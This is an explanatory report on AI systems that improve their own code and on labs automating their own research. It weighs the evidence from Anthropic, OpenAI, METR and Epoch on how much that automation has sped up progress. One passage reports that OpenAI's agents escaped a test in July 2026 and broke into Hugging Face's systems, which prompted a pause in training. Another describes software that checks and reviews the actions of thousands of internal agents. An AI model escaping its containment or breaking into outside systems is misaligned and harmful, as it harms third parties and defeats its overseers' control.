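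The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter its own rules for keeping and picking agents. Zhang and colleagues feared that evolving those rules too could take exponentially more computing power. *Hyperagents* (2026) comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea by letting agents edit the procedure that modifies them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains in more than one field.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source successors to AlphaEvolve, named OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 with the same budget. The method therefore doesn't depend on anything only Google has.

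### What holds these loops back

The most important limit is that the language model itself stays the same during the search. The starting agent solved 14.2 per cent of the Polyglot tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini and 32.0 per cent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the model therefore helped slightly more than 80 rounds of self-improvement did. The evolved agent solved only 33.3 per cent with Claude, so most of the evolved changes had apparently made up for weaknesses that Claude didn't have.

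Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence. The SWE-bench results are much stronger. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent. Improvements to the code around a model can therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the model and the task.

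An agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training is expensive. AlphaEvolve did speed up Gemini's training, but it benefits only once Google has trained a new Gemini model. The time between generations is therefore the time between Gemini models, however fast the search runs.

These systems also need an automatic test. Novikov and colleagues exclude any problem that requires experiments by hand, which leaves out most of biology and medicine. Writing a good test can be slow even in mathematics, and a faster search doesn't necessarily speed it up. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. When a search goes wrong, people may discover something they wanted but had forgotten to include in the score.

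Cost is a further limit, because smaller gains are more expensive to detect. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. With so few tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 6 percentage points, which hardly matters when an improvement adds 20. But to tell an agent that solves 52 per cent of tasks from one that solves 50, researchers would need about 5,000 attempts by each, at about $29,000 per agent. A gain half that size would take four times as many attempts. Good ideas would therefore be harder to recognize as gains shrank, even if they were no harder to find. Cheaper models lower the cost of each attempt, and Zhang and colleagues could test an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini for about $5.

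### Three routes to better AI

Besides writing better code and designs, AI systems can improve later ones by producing better training data or dividing work among themselves more effectively. Human abilities grew in similar ways, as genes changed the design of the brain, people learned from one another, and groups began to specialize.

Genewein and colleagues think that AI systems plausibly already produce better data for their successors. A model that spends a long time on a problem can find an answer it would otherwise have missed, and the next model can learn from that answer to solve similar problems more quickly. Training on such answers changes the model itself, so it avoids the main limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Novikov and colleagues report that some researchers have combined this approach with evolutionary search by retraining the language model as the search goes on. But it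 still requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones, or the next model will learn the mistakes as well.

AlphaEvolve divides its work between a fast Gemini model that supplies many ideas and a slower, more capable one that supplies fewer but better ones. Genewein and colleagues consider large groups of cooperating AI systems a possible path to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organizations of people. Specialization let people build cathedrals and run hospitals without any change in their brains. It may do less for AI systems that all run the same model, because copies are likely to produce the same ideas and overlook the same errors.

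## AI laboratories automating their own research

The companies that train the largest language models also use them to build the next ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures showing that AI does a large and quickly rising share of their research. It is harder to tell whether AI has sped up progress, and until November nearly all the evidence came from the companies themselves.

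### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the latter figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines and not their quality.

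Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible without failing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the starting code 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is weak evidence about real training runs. AlphaEvolve, by comparison, cut the time Google needs to train Gemini by 1 per cent.

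Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

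Most research has no such score, and someone has to judge what to try next. To test how well models make that judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. A laboratory that always followed the model would therefore correct many bad decisions, but it might also replace many good ones with worse ones.

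### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

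The rise began from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's report of Anthropic's post, or from 1 per cent in March, according to Chan and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic. These figures may both be correct, and either way the rise took about half a year.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records and had its own models rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

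Even perfectly accurate ratings would not determine how much faster research goes. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time for the roughly 64 per cent of work at AL3, research would be 2.4 times as fast. The index may also count work that nobody would have done without Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work raises Claude's share without freeing any researcher's time.

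Each agent also gets little human supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it goes ahead, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal. The company's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune reports would set its own research questions and need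 less supervision.

The definition allows a lot of human help. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. In more than half of the successful tasks, a person had stepped in at least once. Researchers also rarely used agents for high-level planning.

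By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Until June, total agent time had been less than total human time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night without solving a problem raises the ratio more than one that solves it in an hour.

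Some everyday evidence from OpenAI is more persuasive. Researchers there now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. Several teams that held office hours for people with failing experiments noticed that fewer came, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody set up these numbers to measure AI, and they suggest that the agents do solve a common kind of problem.

### Outside checks

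METR (2026) first reviewed Anthropic's evidence in May 2026 and judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

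The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported has the same weakness. It was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, who compared their output when using Mythos Preview with what they could produce without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the evidence on automated AI research insufficient in general because it depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

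Other researchers have tested AI systems on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. ISN Systems' *Autonomous AI research is still far away* (2026), which reports on a study of models from the same two families, attributes such failures to a lack of creative problem-solving and research judgement. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach, though they are also the best judges of whether an answer to their question is any good.

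Another automated system did better, though against a lower standard. It came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues cite it as an early proof of concept. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI, however, reports that success rates on the tasks its researchers set generally rose between January and July.

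### Why more code need not mean more progress

The whole world is producing more code, but software is probably not improving as fast as the amount of code is growing. GitHub, the site where most programmers store their work, received about a billion changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. AI makes code so easy to produce that people have it write a lot they would never have bothered to write themselves. Someone also has to check the code, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated reviewer now helps, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

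Even a real gain in researchers' output brings a smaller gain in AI progress, because researchers share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. A model from the AI Futures Project puts the figure at around eight times. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40 times.

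The last column of the table shows how much the reported fourfold gain would then speed up progress, assuming that each further doubling of researchers' speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

| Who made the estimate | Gain in researchers' speed that doubles progress | Effect of a fourfold gain on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
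| Anthropic | about 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |

The estimates in the middle column are mostly guesswork, but even under the most optimistic one, a fourfold gain shrinks to less than twofold. If the staff overestimated their own gain, every figure in the last column is too high.

### What the trend lines show

Another approach is to look only at how quickly the companies' models improve. One measure is a model's time horizon, METR's term for the length of task that the model completes in half its attempts. METR set the lengths by timing programmers it hired to do the tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes people about eight hours.

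| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1½ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Anthropic says the time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. This growth rate seems to have increased only once. The horizon doubled about every two and a half months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about every four months from there to Claude Opus 4.6. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, but they don't show that the doubling time kept shrinking either. The test has also run out of hard tasks. METR described Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure, so the time horizon can't show whether progress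 sped up after that.

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't saturate as easily. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each of its many tests and the capability of each model, so it can compare models that never took the same test. It found that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. The best score has since risen at a steady pace, about 14 points a year from September 2024 according to Epoch's more recent figures. It was 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

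AI-written code can't have caused the change of 2024, since Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code until 2025. Epoch AI notes that the change came at about the same time as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a shift by laboratories to reinforcement learning. People invented those methods. The laboratories have also bought far more chips and hired more people, and either can make models improve faster without help from AI.

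The same problem arose when Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored well above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the index, but the size of the acceleration depended on where the company placed the break in the trend. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The steeper slope depends almost entirely on one model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's analysis, reports that the company credited the rise to human research. It adds that the slope reflects the work that went into a model and can't show what that model will contribute to the next one.

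### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI has sped up AI progress comes from a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. They found that capabilities are now advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi. METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

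METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after the 2024 change, so if METR is right, the pace at Anthropic has risen a second time, this time mainly because of AI. The result surprised people at METR. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The steady trend in Epoch's index doesn't contradict this, because Epoch follows the best released model from any company, while METR looked at one company and could include its unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can argue that the only change was a single jump with Mythos Preview. Including the internal models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

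Anthropic had been more cautious in September. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but found no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. The two results are closer than they sound, because if the pace has doubled and AI caused a little over half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.5 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

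Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell by how much, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

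METR's study is better evidence than any survey, because METR had access to the data and reached its own conclusions. But it covers one company over about a year, and its lower estimate of 1.3 times would be a modest change. It also doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself. Anthropic was still adding chips, and Cunningham and colleagues had estimated in September that the feedback was too weak to keep progress accelerating without more chips.

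### Whether the pauses of 2026 distort the trend

OpenAI interrupted its training in July 2026, after its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

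A second restriction had much less effect on the total computing power used for experiments. On 7 August OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities and limited where people could run it. The following week, the computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. But researchers moved to other models, where use rose by 17 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI also had more chips than before.

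Pauses this short hardly affect the long-run trend. At 15 points a year, a two-week delay is worth about 0.6 points on Epoch's index, while the range of uncertainty for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, spans almost 7 points. A six-month delay would be worth about 7 points and much easier to see. The trend also leaves out finished models that companies decide not to release. Delays and unreleased models both make progress look slower than it is, so pauses can't explain the acceleration METR found.

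### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most described AI becoming very good at coding and then at AI research, but they disagreed about what would come next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories, who see unreleased models but also have a stake in the outcome.

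Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This share probably overstates how common the worry is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and others through their own contacts. People who take the idea seriously were therefore more likely to be invited, and perhaps more likely to accept.

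Seventeen expected companies to keep more of their best research systems to themselves. Their reasons included that companies would want to avoid helping competitors and that chips might be worth more for research than for serving customers. Part of the acceleration that METR's study later found was visible only in models the public could not use, so measuring only public models would have missed it.

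Some participants' descriptions of AI capabilities were out of date before the study was published. They said the systems of the time could handle software tasks of one or two hours, and they expected later ones to manage projects of 40 hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks by February 2026, a month before publication.
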